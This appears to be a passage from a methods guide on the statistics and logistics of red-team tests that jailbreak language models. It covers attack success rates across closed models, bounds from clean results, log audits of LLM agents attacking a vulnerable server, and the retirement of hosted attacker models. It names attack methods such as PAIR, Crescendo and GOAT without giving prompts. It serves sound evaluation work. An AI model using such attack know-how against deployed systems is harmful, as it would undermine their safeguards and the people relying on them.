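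The example is favourable because exactly the same goals are hard for both models. If the correlation between $p_i$ and $q_i$ were 0.5, the paired design would need about 295 goals with one conversation each, or 108 with five. If the claim covers only the listed goals, the $\sigma_\delta^2/n$ term disappears and only the total number of conversations matters.

To calculate the margin from real data, the tester subtracts one model's success rate from the other's on each goal, takes the standard deviation of those differences and divides it by $\sqrt{n}$. The calculation requires the verdicts for every goal, which is a good reason to publish them.

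### Counting runs instead of conversations

Bjarnason and colleagues plan comparisons in whole runs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, the number of runs per agent for 80% power is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The first three columns of run counts below are theirs, for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiments with 500 coding tasks. The last column uses the same formula for the earlier example of 50 goals, where a single run has a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

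| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 | σ = 5.5 (50 goals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 | 471 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 | 118 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The best-known entry is that detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs when the standard deviation is 1.5. Those nine runs contain 4,500 attempts per agent. Nine runs of a 50-goal attack benchmark would give only 450 conversations per model, and detecting a 2-point difference there would take about 5,900.

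The formula assumes that both agents have the same standard deviation, that the tester already knows it, and that run scores follow a normal curve. Bjarnason and colleagues checked the last assumption on their 12 configurations, and 11 passed, though they acknowledge that ten runs per configuration allow only a weak check. The assumption that the tester knows the standard deviation matters more. It can't be calculated from the total of a single run per agent, so the entries of 1 only work if the tester gets it from elsewhere, such as a pilot. If the tester estimates it from the same runs, the requirement of nine runs rises to about ten.

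Detecting the 2-point difference with 95% power takes 15 runs instead of nine. Keeping the original power but using a stricter significance threshold of 1%, which is sensible for someone making several comparisons, takes 14.

The standard deviation between runs on fixed tasks does not include $\sigma_\delta^2$. A significant result based on it therefore shows that one agent is better on those 500 tasks, and a claim about other tasks needs the wider margin from the paired formula.

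### Reporting the best of five runs

Publishing only the highest score from several runs biases the result upward, regardless of the target. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean. In the 50-goal example, where the standard deviation is 5.5 points, that is $1.16 \times 5.5 = 6.4$ points, so a true rate of 40% would appear as about 46%. A developer who published the lowest of five runs would report about 34% for the same model and attacker.

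The bias from reporting only the best run grows slowly with the number of runs, from 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two to 1.54 for the best of ten. One coding agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 23.9% over ten runs, and its best run scored 26.4%.

Reporting only the best of several runs distorts comparisons most. If two attackers are equally good and a paper reports the best of five runs for its own and a single run for the other, its own will come out ahead about five times in six. The same bias arises less visibly when a researcher tries five versions of the attacker's instructions on one set of goals and keeps the highest-scoring one, because some of that version's lead is luck. Running the chosen version again and reporting only the new result removes the bias.

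In the example, the best run's 46% does not estimate either the 40% or ASR@5, which is about 70%.

### Cisco's ranking of 15 closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), written for the networking company Cisco, ranks 15 closed models from five companies. The multi-turn ASR runs from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning. Cisco sells AI Defense, which tests models for weaknesses and adds guardrails, so Cisco gains commercially from evidence that models are weak on their own.

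The study covers 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, an average of about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. Its ASR is the percentage of attacks that succeed, not of conversations. The published percentages confirm this, because 52 successes in 466 attacks give the 11.16% reported for Claude Opus 4.5, and no whole number of successes in 97 conversations does.

With nearly five attacks per conversation, the margins of error depend on whether attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Conley and Chang calculate their margins as if all attacks were independent. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals under that assumption and under the opposite extreme, in which all attacks in a conversation share one outcome and each conversation counts once. Both sets of intervals use the average counts per model.

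| Model | ASR | Interval, 466 attacks | Interval, 97 conversations | Separable from the next row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 88.30% | 85.1–90.9 | 80.4–93.3 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.35% | 69.2–77.2 | 63.8–81.1 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 43.47% | 39.0–48.0 | 34.0–53.4 | Only if attacks are independent |
| Nova Micro | 30.85% | 26.8–35.2 | 22.5–40.6 | No |
| Nova Lite | 28.87% | 24.9–33.1 | 20.8–38.6 | No |
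| GPT-5.4 | 24.68% | 21.0–28.8 | 17.2–34.1 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.50% | 19.9–27.6 | 16.2–32.8 | Only if attacks are independent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.20% | 13.1–19.8 | 10.2–24.8 | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.53% | 10.7–16.9 | 8.1–21.7 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.36% | 10.6–16.8 | 8.0–21.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.97% | 10.2–16.3 | 7.7–21.1 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 12.61% | 9.9–15.9 | 7.4–20.7 | No |
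| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.18% | 9.5–15.5 | 7.1–20.2 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.16% | 8.6–14.3 | 6.3–19.0 | No |
| Nova 2 Lite | 7.89% | 5.8–10.7 | 4.0–15.0 | – |

The last column comes from a test of each difference, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. Of the 14 neighbouring pairs, four differ significantly if attacks are independent and two if each conversation counts once. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, where Conley and Chang separate their "intermediate" and "lower" bands, is 2.8 standard errors if attacks are independent, just short of the stricter threshold appropriate for 14 comparisons.

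The order of the seven models from Claude Opus 4.6 down to Claude Opus 4.5 is mostly noise. Separating Haiku 4.5 from Sonnet 4.6, which differ by 0.17 points, would take more than 600,000 independent attacks on each model. Conley and Chang warn against reading much into small differences in rank and say the order could shift if someone repeated the tests.

A paired analysis might distinguish more models with neighbouring scores, since Cisco states in a blog post that all the models faced the same prompt banks under the same test software. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite, a correlation of about 0.25 between their verdicts on matching attacks would make the 3.3-point gap significant, if attacks were otherwise independent. Checking this would require the verdicts for each attack, but the report gives only totals.

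The large differences are too big to be due to chance. The success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast is 44.8 points lower with reasoning on, a gap of more than seven standard errors even when each conversation counts once. The rates may still be a poor guide to real attacks, because Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates and used its own pipeline to judge the results.

### What no successes in 100 conversations shows

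Cisco's results by subject area mostly cover five attacks per model. A model that resists all five could still have a true success rate as high as 45%. The calculation asks how high the rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If each of $n$ independent conversations succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

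$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation is called the rule of three. For no successes in 100 conversations, the bound is about 3%. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, at 3.6%.)

An upper bound of 3% does not rule out a serious weakness. A model with a true attack success rate of 2% would show no successes in 100 conversations 13% of the time. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, each in its own conversation with a 2% chance of success, has a probability of $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%, of succeeding at least once.

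That 64% applies to a single goal. For a set of goals whose chances average 2%, 64% is the highest possible ASR@50, and the actual figure is lower if some goals are much harder than others.

Running one conversation on each of 100 goals bounds the average success rate but gives almost no information about any particular goal, since an attacker with a 90% chance of reaching a goal still fails one time in ten. A company worried about one specific action should run all 100 conversations on that action.

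Claiming a success rate below 1% takes 299 conversations without a success, and claiming one below 0.1% takes 2,995. If one conversation succeeds, the 1% claim takes 473 conversations. These upper bounds on the success rate cover only the successes that the judge recognises. If the judge misses a fifth of successes, a bound of 3% becomes 3.7%.

### Kaur's limits on clean results

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out which safety claims a clean result can support. No successes on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, puts the upper bound at 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur also turns the question round and calculates how often a model with a given true rate would pass without a single harmful reply:

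| True rate of harmful replies | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

So a clean AdvBench result is good evidence against a rate of 1% but poor evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because a model with a rate of 0.1% would get a clean result more often than not.

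Kaur's main measure is how far a clean result should shift the odds between a rate $p$ and an acceptable rate of half that size. The odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

With 520 prompts, this factor is 0.07 for a rate of 1% but 0.77 for a rate of 0.1%. Cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458 prompts at a rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. Kaur uses 100,000 trials as an example of the most that anyone could feasibly run. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean trials would not halve the odds, and the evidence would have to come from something other than a benchmark.

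The exact limit depends on setting the acceptable rate at half the rate being tested. If the alternative were a model that never fails, 520 prompts without a failure would multiply the odds of a 0.1% rate by 0.59 instead of 0.77. That is still weak evidence, so Kaur's conclusion about rare harms changes little.

Bounding one model's rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models with low rates. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean prompts. Distinguishing a model with a 0.5% rate from one with a 1% rate takes 4,670 prompts per model, a figure given in both the power table and Kaur. A developer with a few hundred clean prompts can therefore say that a new model's rate is probably below 1%, but usually can't say that it is safer than the previous model.

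All these bounds assume roughly independent trials. Benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts, which makes a clean result by luck more likely. In Kaur's example, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective number of trials to 29% of the total. For the 520 prompts, that would raise the bound from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

A failure rate also depends on whether evaluators count prompts or replies. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports 4 problem cases among 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2% with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The 4 cases are prompts, and Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, so the rate per reply could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, depending on how many of the five replies were harmful in each case.

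Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial when the attacker adapts, for the same reason that the campaign is the unit of repetition for attackers with memory. A failed campaign of a hundred messages is therefore one trial with no successful attack, and the rule of three doesn't apply to the individual messages.

One failed campaign can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the attacker succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. Suppose an attacker succeeds in 90% of campaigns against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one. A failure then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are illustrative, and the success rate against acceptable models is hard to measure. The rate against unsafe models is easier to estimate, by running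 the same attacker against a model known to be vulnerable. Without that check, a failed campaign may only mean that the attacker was weak or that its control code was broken.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

When some attempts do succeed, a tester can try to predict how often a more persistent attacker would succeed. The formula given earlier for predicting ASR@1000 from ASR@100 comes from Feng and colleagues' SABER method. SABER fits the beta distribution to the number of successes on each goal, so it allows for the possibility that a goal with 2 successes in 100 attempts has a true success rate other than 2%. The fitted value of $\alpha$ depends mainly on how many goals have a very small chance of success, because those are the goals still unbroken after 100 attempts.

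A low success rate on single attempts can be misleading, as one of their tests shows. The attack randomly alters letters, and the fitted distribution gives it an average chance of about 3% per attempt against Llama 3.1 8B. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 88.0% of goals. SABER predicted 88.9% from 100 attempts per goal.

To measure the error, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 goals and drew smaller samples from them. The average error of 1.7 points given earlier covers 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results average 1.66.) Half of the combinations had true rates above 97%, where predictions are unlikely to be far off. The other six had an average error of 2.5 points, compared with 17.3 for the shortcut that relies on each goal's observed rate. The largest error was 6 points, a prediction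 of 82.5% for a true rate of 88.6%. Most of the errors were underestimates, which are worse for a safety claim than overestimates.

The beta distribution passed their statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. It tended to fit badly when unusually many goals almost always or almost never succeeded. A variant of the model allows a fixed share of goals to be unbreakable, so the curve levels off below 100%, but 100 failed attempts at a goal can't distinguish a zero chance of success from a chance of one in 10,000. If no attempt succeeds on any goal, $\alpha$ can't be estimated, so SABER can't support a claim of a near-zero rate and the tester still needs the rule of three.

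SABER also assumes that a goal's chance of success is the same on every attempt, which isn't true if the attacker learns from its failures. For example, a goal with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of being reached within 100 attempts. If the chance per attempt stays the same, the chance of reaching the goal within 1,000 attempts is 63%. If the attacker learns enough by the 100th attempt to triple its chance per attempt, that figure is 94%. If it has run out of ideas by then and only repeats itself, the figure stays at 10%. The first 100 attempts look the same in all three cases, so fitting a curve to them can't show which case applies. The figure would also stop rising if the provider blocked the account after repeated attacks.

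Attackers that start every conversation afresh, such as Crescendo and GOAT, fit the assumption better because they adapt only within a conversation. But Feng and colleagues tested only single-message attacks, and running 100 conversations for each of 159 goals would take 15,900 in total. Smaller samples may be enough, since their average error was 3.4 points with five attempts per goal, or about 800 attempts in total. For an attacker that keeps notes between conversations, each attempt in the formula would have to be a complete campaign, and the formula would then predict the result of 1,000 campaigns.

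## Running the batch and auditing the logs

The formulas for margins of error assume that every conversation ran as planned. But an expired password or an overloaded server can end a conversation early, and some test programs record that as a failed attack, which can make the target look safer than it is.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) gives an extreme example from automated mathematics. After a spending limit was reached and a credential expired, whole batches of tasks used up their allowed rounds without calling the model, and the software recorded them as ordinary failures to find a proof. In an attack test, the same fault would count these runs as failed attacks and give the target a perfect score.

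### Why stopping at a good figure biases it

Suppose every conversation has a 40% chance of success, and a developer plans 100 conversations but stops after 50 if the success rate so far is below 40%. About 45% of such tests stop early, with an average rate of 34%. Over all tests, the published rate averages 38.6%, because the developer reports a low halfway rate as it stands, while a high one tends to fall back toward 40% over the next 50 conversations. Checking more often would give the developer more chances to stop when the rate is low by chance.

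Early stopping can do more damage to comparisons. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated trials in which two groups did not differ. Testing the data up to 100 times as it came in, and stopping at the first result significant at the 5% level, produced a false difference in 37.6% of trials, against 5.1% with a single test at the end. Even five evenly spaced tests raise the false-positive rate to about 14%.

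A tester can still check the results early if the plan allows for it. One check halfway at a significance threshold of about 0.5%, followed by a final test at about 4.8%, keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. If the test stops halfway, the observed difference tends to be too large and needs a correction.

Stopping once the margin of error is narrow enough is much safer, because the decision depends mainly on how much data there is. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that works this way. In nine trials on question and writing benchmarks, it would have cut the number of planned attempts by between 57% and 97%, with scores that differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average. None of the trials involved attacks. The method requires items in random order and a model that behaves the same throughout the test.

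A long series of failures also makes the interval narrow, so when the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is. To support a claim that a rate is close to zero, it is simpler to fix the number of conversations using the rule of three.

### Order and settings

If a tester finishes every conversation with one model before starting on the next, anything that changes in between will look like a difference between the models. Working in blocks, each with one conversation per model and goal in random order, is better because a change in the judge or the network then affects all models about equally. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework, can shuffle the goals, but Pilditch notes that this option is off by default. If the attacker carries memory between goals, the tester should interleave whole campaigns.

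The control code should also send every sampling setting with every request. If it leaves one out, the provider's default applies, and defaults differ. Erdem lists a default temperature of 1.0 for Anthropic and OpenAI and 0.8 for Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer. The same temperature may also have different effects across providers, since Anthropic's scale ends at 1 and OpenAI's at 2.

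The same applies to top-p, the maximum reply length and the amount of conversation history each model receives. UK AISI's *inspect ai* lists separate limits on messages, tokens, turns and time. The time limit is the riskiest for repeatability, because a slow server leaves the attacker fewer turns.

### Rules for conversations that go wrong

Testers need to decide how to count errors before they see any results, since otherwise they can choose the rule that gives the figure they want. These defaults suit most attack tests:

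| Event | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's server returns an error | Resend the same call after a pause, up to a fixed number of times | The error usually has nothing to do with the attack |
| The attacker refuses to write the attack | Count a failure and report the number of refusals | The refusal limits the attacker but says nothing about the target |
| The control code can't read the attacker's message | Send a fixed number of reminders about the format, then count a failure | Bad formatting makes the attacker less effective |
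| The conversation reaches the turn limit | Count a failure | The limit is part of the attacker's budget |
| The conversation runs out of time | Count a failure if the attacker used the time, or an error if the provider was slow | Only the attacker's own delays belong in its score |
| The judge gives no readable verdict | Judge the stored transcript again | A missing verdict is not a verdict of "harmless" |

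A provider's safety filter can also block a message. If the filter blocks the attacker's output, the event belongs with attacker refusals. If the filter protects the target, it is part of the target's resistance.

Excluding runs where the attacker refused would change the mix of goals, because attackers probably refuse the most harmful goals most often. A tester who wants to measure only the target can also report the rate without those runs and list the goals that dropped out.

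After a server error, resending the failed call is better than restarting the conversation. If successful attacks take three turns, unsuccessful ones take ten, and each turn has a 2% chance of a server error, about 94% of the successful attacks finish without an error, but only 82% of the unsuccessful ones do. With a true success rate of 40%, dropping the interrupted conversations gives a measured rate of 43.4%. Restarting them until they finish gives the same figure, because longer conversations are still more likely to be interrupted again. Resending only the failed call avoids this bias because the same conversation continues.

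Some errors will remain after all retries, and they can change a score substantially. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested models on 30 mathematics problems and excluded server errors by the same rule for every model. One Mistral model had eight server errors and solved 20 of the other 22 problems. Its score is 91% if the errors are excluded and 67% if they count as failures, so readers need to know how many errors there were.

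Test software does not settle these questions by itself. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* separates wrong answers from missing answers, malfunctions and cases where the scorer reaches no verdict. But Inspect does not retry failed items by default, and UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes an option that scores an interrupted item on whatever it had produced. In an attack test, that option would usually count the interrupted item as a failed attack. LangChain's *evaluate with retry* suggests keeping failed runs out of the log and repeating them, which is convenient but leaves an auditor unable to tell how many there were.

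### Erdem's 400 attacks on one server

Happe and Cito's *Getting pwn'd by AI* (2023) describes how GPT-3.5 chose different commands each time it attacked the same vulnerable machine, and how the results converged only over tens of runs. The paper gives no success rates. Erdem's single-author preprint of May 2026 measured this variation with 100 runs for each of four models.

The server had three known weaknesses: a flawed web shop, a login with a weak password and a file store open to anyone. Full success meant exploiting all three. Fixed rules decided whether each attack had worked, and no language model defended the server, so neither a judge model nor a target model added randomness. Erdem counted two runs as using the same strategy if they went through the same sequence of phases, such as scanning the server and then attacking the web shop.

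| Attacker model | Full success, of 100 runs | Different strategies | How the other runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 8 gave up early, 7 reached the step limit |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | 39 met server errors |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 23 reached the step limit, 21 stopped before finishing |
| Qwen2.5-coder 14B | 25 | 69 | 52 stopped before finishing, 20 gave up early, 3 reached the step limit |

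The strategy counts partly reflect run length. GPT-4o-mini took 24 steps on average and Qwen 12, and a longer run has more chances to differ from the others. The control code also influenced the sequences by prompting a model to move on after three steps in the same attack phase. Different strategies often led to the same outcome, as each of GPT-4o-mini's 56 successful runs followed a different sequence.

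### What Erdem's audit found

An early draft reported that Claude refused in 42% of its runs. Erdem checked the full logs and found that all 91 "refusals" were the same error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers. The control code had labelled every failed call to Anthropic, except rate-limit errors, as a refusal. It retried the call if a labelled failure came in the first two steps and ended the run if it came later.

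The timing supports his correction. The error messages arrived in about half a second, while Claude's real replies took two to five seconds. One run had also completed four normal steps under the same instructions before the error appeared. 42 runs had at least one overload error, and 39 of them ended before the attack was complete.

The audit also showed that the code had never sent a temperature to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0 while the other models ran at 0.3. Erdem no longer compares the variety of Claude's strategies with that of the other models, which is sensible because a higher temperature would tend to increase variety.

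The models also received different amounts of history. Qwen, which ran locally, kept the whole conversation, but the code cut the three hosted models' history to the opening messages and the last ten. Qwen reused passwords from one service on another in 57% of runs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, while Claude and Gemini never did. Erdem suggests that the difference in history could explain why Qwen reused passwords and Claude and Gemini didn't, but GPT-4o-mini had the same shortened history as those two. The order of attack may matter more, because Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually started with the file store, where the passwords were.

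Other problems are harder to assess. The program automatically deleted and repeated every run in which it couldn't identify any phase, so the remaining logs can't show how often this happened. A scanning tool also kept its findings between runs, so all but two of the 400 runs started with them. Erdem estimates that the stored findings shortened each run by 5 to 30 seconds without changing the number of steps.

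He also tested the models one after another, so all of Claude's runs fell during a seven-hour period of heavy load at Anthropic. Spreading them over the study's full 60 hours would probably have exposed fewer of them to the errors.

### Two success rates for Claude: 61% and 100%

Claude's success rate is 61% (61 of 100) if the 39 interrupted runs count as failures. It is 100% (61 of 61) if they are excluded, because the log records no other failures for Claude. The Wilson interval for 61 of 61 is 94% to 100%.

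The 61% reflects the whole set-up on one night, including an overloaded provider and control code that did not retry after an overload. The 100% is a better estimate of how Claude performs when the service works, which is what a comparison of models should measure. The choice changes the ranking because Gemini's 85% falls between the two figures.

Excluding only the interrupted runs is slightly biased toward success, because a run that met an overload error can count as a success but never as a failure. Three such runs succeeded and remain among the 61. Excluding all 42 affected runs removes this bias and leaves 58 successes out of 58, so the success rate is still 100%. The difference could be large in a test where more of the affected runs recovered.

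Both 100% figures depend on the assumption that the affected runs would otherwise have gone like the rest. Without that assumption, the data show only that Claude would have succeeded in 61 to 100 of its 100 runs.

Erdem's sensitivity analysis handles the server errors incorrectly. It reduces Claude's sample to the 61 uninterrupted runs and widens the margin of error to match, but it keeps a success rate of about 60%, which Erdem argues the errors did not bias. All 61 of those runs succeeded, so counting the interrupted runs as failures lowered the rate by 39 points. The errors also account for the whole fall in Claude's success with the database exploit between the first and second halves of its runs.

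These success rates are a poor guide to how often an attacker can obtain harmful text from a model, because the server could not refuse and its weaknesses stayed the same. However, the faults in the code and logs could occur in any attack test, and running each model at least 30 times, as Erdem advises, would not have exposed them.

### What to store in the log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a log must cover what the agent received, what it did at each step, and how the grader reached its decision. A final score is not enough to explain a failure. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), GPT-4o fell short of a full score in 7 of 18 runs, but the logs held only one summary record per run, so the causes could only be inferred.

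For an attack test, the log needs these fields:

| Part of the test | What to store | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Goals, number of conversations, order, stopping rule and rules for errors | Early stopping or rules that changed later |
| Start of a conversation | Goal, repeat number, code version, time, and the contents of any memory or cache | Information left over from earlier runs |
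| Each call to a model | The full request as sent, the model version that replied, the raw reply, any error code, the duration and the number of retries | Missing settings, shortened history, server errors or the wrong model |
| Actions of the control code | Reminders, forced changes of approach and deleted messages | Behaviour that comes from the code |
| End of a conversation | One reason from a fixed list that separates refusals, errors, turn limits and time limits | Errors labelled as refusals |
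| Judging | The judge's input, instructions, raw output and final verdict | Unreadable verdicts counted as harmless |

Storing every request in full takes a lot of space because each one repeats the conversation so far. UK AISI's *Log Files* reports that a more compact format made typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

### Checks before calculating a success rate

The tester should hide the verdicts during the first five checks, so that decisions about what to exclude can't depend on the outcome.

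1. Compare the log with the plan. Every goal and repeat should appear once, along with any attempts that the program abandoned or restarted.
2. Confirm that every conversation contains a real reply from the attacker and, unless the attacker refused, one from the target. This would catch an expired credential.
3. Compare the settings in every request, and the model version in every reply, with the plan.
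4. Count errors, refusals and timeouts by model, goal and hour. Many "refusals" within a few hours suggest a server fault.
5. Search for identical replies and unusually fast ones. Either search would have found Erdem's 91 errors.
6. Read transcripts from every category, including ordinary successes and failures, and all the goals on which nearly every attacker fails.

Kirgis and colleagues show how much the last check can matter. They examined a customer-service test in which a simulated user talks to an agent. They began with the tasks that almost every agent failed, and found that half of the test's 50 tasks had faults such as wrong reference answers or unclear instructions. Removing those tasks raised the average all-5 rate of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a rate of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. A search that starts from failures mostly finds faults that lower the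 score, so testers should examine successes just as closely. If a language model sorts the transcripts, Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing its labels with human ones on transcripts that weren't used to write its instructions.

The code that handles errors needs an audit too. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) lists 76 places where its test software handled an error, eight of which could hide a failed run or record the wrong reason it ended. Testing the software on records with known defects before the main test can reveal such faults. *EnvOS* (2026) did this for agents that operate a computer. Every scorer it tried detected a missing transcript, but several of them accepted runs that a provider's limit had cut short or that had used the wrong model.

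## When a hosted attacker model is updated or retired

Even a test with fixed goals, clean logs and enough conversations cannot be repeated if the provider changes the attacker model. A dated model name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to a snapshot, a version the provider says it will not alter. A general name, such as gpt-4o, is an alias that the provider can later point to a different snapshot.

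### How a hosted attacker can change

| Change | Can the user detect it? |
|---|---|
| The provider points an alias at a new model | Yes, if the log stores the exact version given in each reply |
| The serving software or safety filters change behind the same name | Only through the effects, such as more refusals or a different success rate against a fixed target |
| A default setting changes | Not from the log, but sending every setting with every request prevents it |
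| The provider restricts access | Usually, because requests fail |
| The provider retires the snapshot | Yes, because requests fail, unless the platform substitutes another model |

Changes to software and filters are the hardest to detect because the logged model version stays the same. New filters are especially likely to affect attacker agents, whose instructions describe attack techniques and are sent to the provider with every request. A filter for harmful input could therefore block an attacker without ordinary users noticing. A sudden rise in refusals would suggest such a change, but an update that only makes the attacker more cautious may leave no sign except a lower success rate.

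Restricted access affects attacker agents more than most other uses, because providers have reasons to limit who can use a model that is good at attacking. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 announces two access tiers for approved security defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Their model names end in "latest", which suggests they are aliases rather than fixed versions. OpenAI recommends replacing another restricted model, gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, with the most capable cyber model available to the user, so two teams that follow this advice could end up with different attackers.

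Retirement is normally obvious because requests fail. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired Claude model return a "not found" error. But some platforms upgrade users to another model automatically. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party monitoring page and so weaker evidence than Microsoft's own schedule, lists automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on Microsoft's Azure cloud from 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement. During those weeks, an attacker agent could keep running on a different model without returning an error. The version check described earlier would catch such a substitution.

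### How much notice providers give

| Type of model | Minimum notice before shutdown |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants such as coding models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models with less notice for safety or compliance reasons. In its November 2026 list, it gives GPT-5 exactly six months' notice, with a shutdown on 11 December 2026. The August and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o get only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, which is half the stated minimum for generally available models. OpenAI gives no reason for this in the list. Anthropic warns that retirement dates on cloud platforms, even those it operates, can differ from the dates on its own service.

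Judging by the dates in their names, GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot has a scheduled life of about 40 months, GPT-5's August 2025 snapshot 16 months, and GPT-5.4 nano's March 2026 snapshot just over 12. This comparison exaggerates any trend, because a recent model can only be on a retirement list if its scheduled life is short. Still, anyone planning to test new targets every quarter for two years should expect their hosted attacker to be retired before the tests end.

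A provider can even retire an attacker model before the paper that used it is published. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a red-teaming agent on gpt-5.1-codex. OpenAI shut that model down on 23 July 2026, and the paper appeared in September.

Retirement lists are also not fully reliable. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed gpt-4-1106-preview both among models shut down in March and among those due to shut down in October. OpenAI's API returns a shutdown date for some models, so the control code can check for one before each batch.

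The recommended replacement can change too. In August, OpenAI advised GPT-5 users to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it advised GPT-6.1 Sol. If a tester says only that they switched to the recommended replacement, readers can't tell which version became the new attacker.

OpenAI's fine-tuned models, which customers train further on their own examples, shut down with the model they are based on. From 6 January 2027, existing customers can no longer create new fine-tuned models through the self-service platform, so a team that trained its own hosted attacker may be unable to train a successor there. OpenAI has also scheduled its evaluation platform and its store of reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, so it is safer for testers to keep an attacker's instructions in their own files.

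### What providers promise about retired models

Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore make a retired model available again, but the commitment does not give testers access. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement takes models away from researchers who need them for comparative studies. It hopes to make past models available again but has not set a date.

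Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the retirement date as 5 January 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not shut the model down completely, partly because it was popular, but made no similar commitment for future models. Anthropic's reason is that running costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers.

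OpenAI's November page contains no promise to keep weights. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond the shutdown date through the company's sales team. That could allow an important series of tests to continue, but most academic groups probably could not afford it.

Reopening access to a retired model would not fully restore an old attacker either. The weights would be the same, but the provider might serve them with new software and add new filters.

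### Which published attackers still run

| Attacker | Model that writes the attack | Can anyone still run it in December 2026? | Judge in the original set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mixtral 8x7B | Yes, from the open weights | Llama Guard, open |
| TAP | Vicuna-13B | Yes, from the open weights | GPT-4, almost certainly gone |
| Crescendo | GPT-4 | Almost certainly not | GPT-4, almost certainly gone |
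| GOAT | Unnamed model trained to help with any request | Not outside its developer, Meta | Llama 3 70B, open |
| The five attacks in *MT-JailBench* | Qwen-2.5-32B | Yes, from the open weights | GPT-4o, until 14 January 2027 at the latest |

All the GPT-4 snapshots in OpenAI's August list had shutdown dates in March or October 2026, and none appears among the upcoming shutdowns in November, so they have almost certainly been shut down.

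Of the five, only PAIR has an attacker and a judge that outsiders can run indefinitely. TAP's attacker is open, but its judge guides the search, so a new judge would change the attack as well as the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues used an open attacker in *MT-JailBench* but identified the judge only as "GPT-4o", without specifying a snapshot. From mid-January 2027, nobody will be able to repeat those verdicts through OpenAI's standard service.

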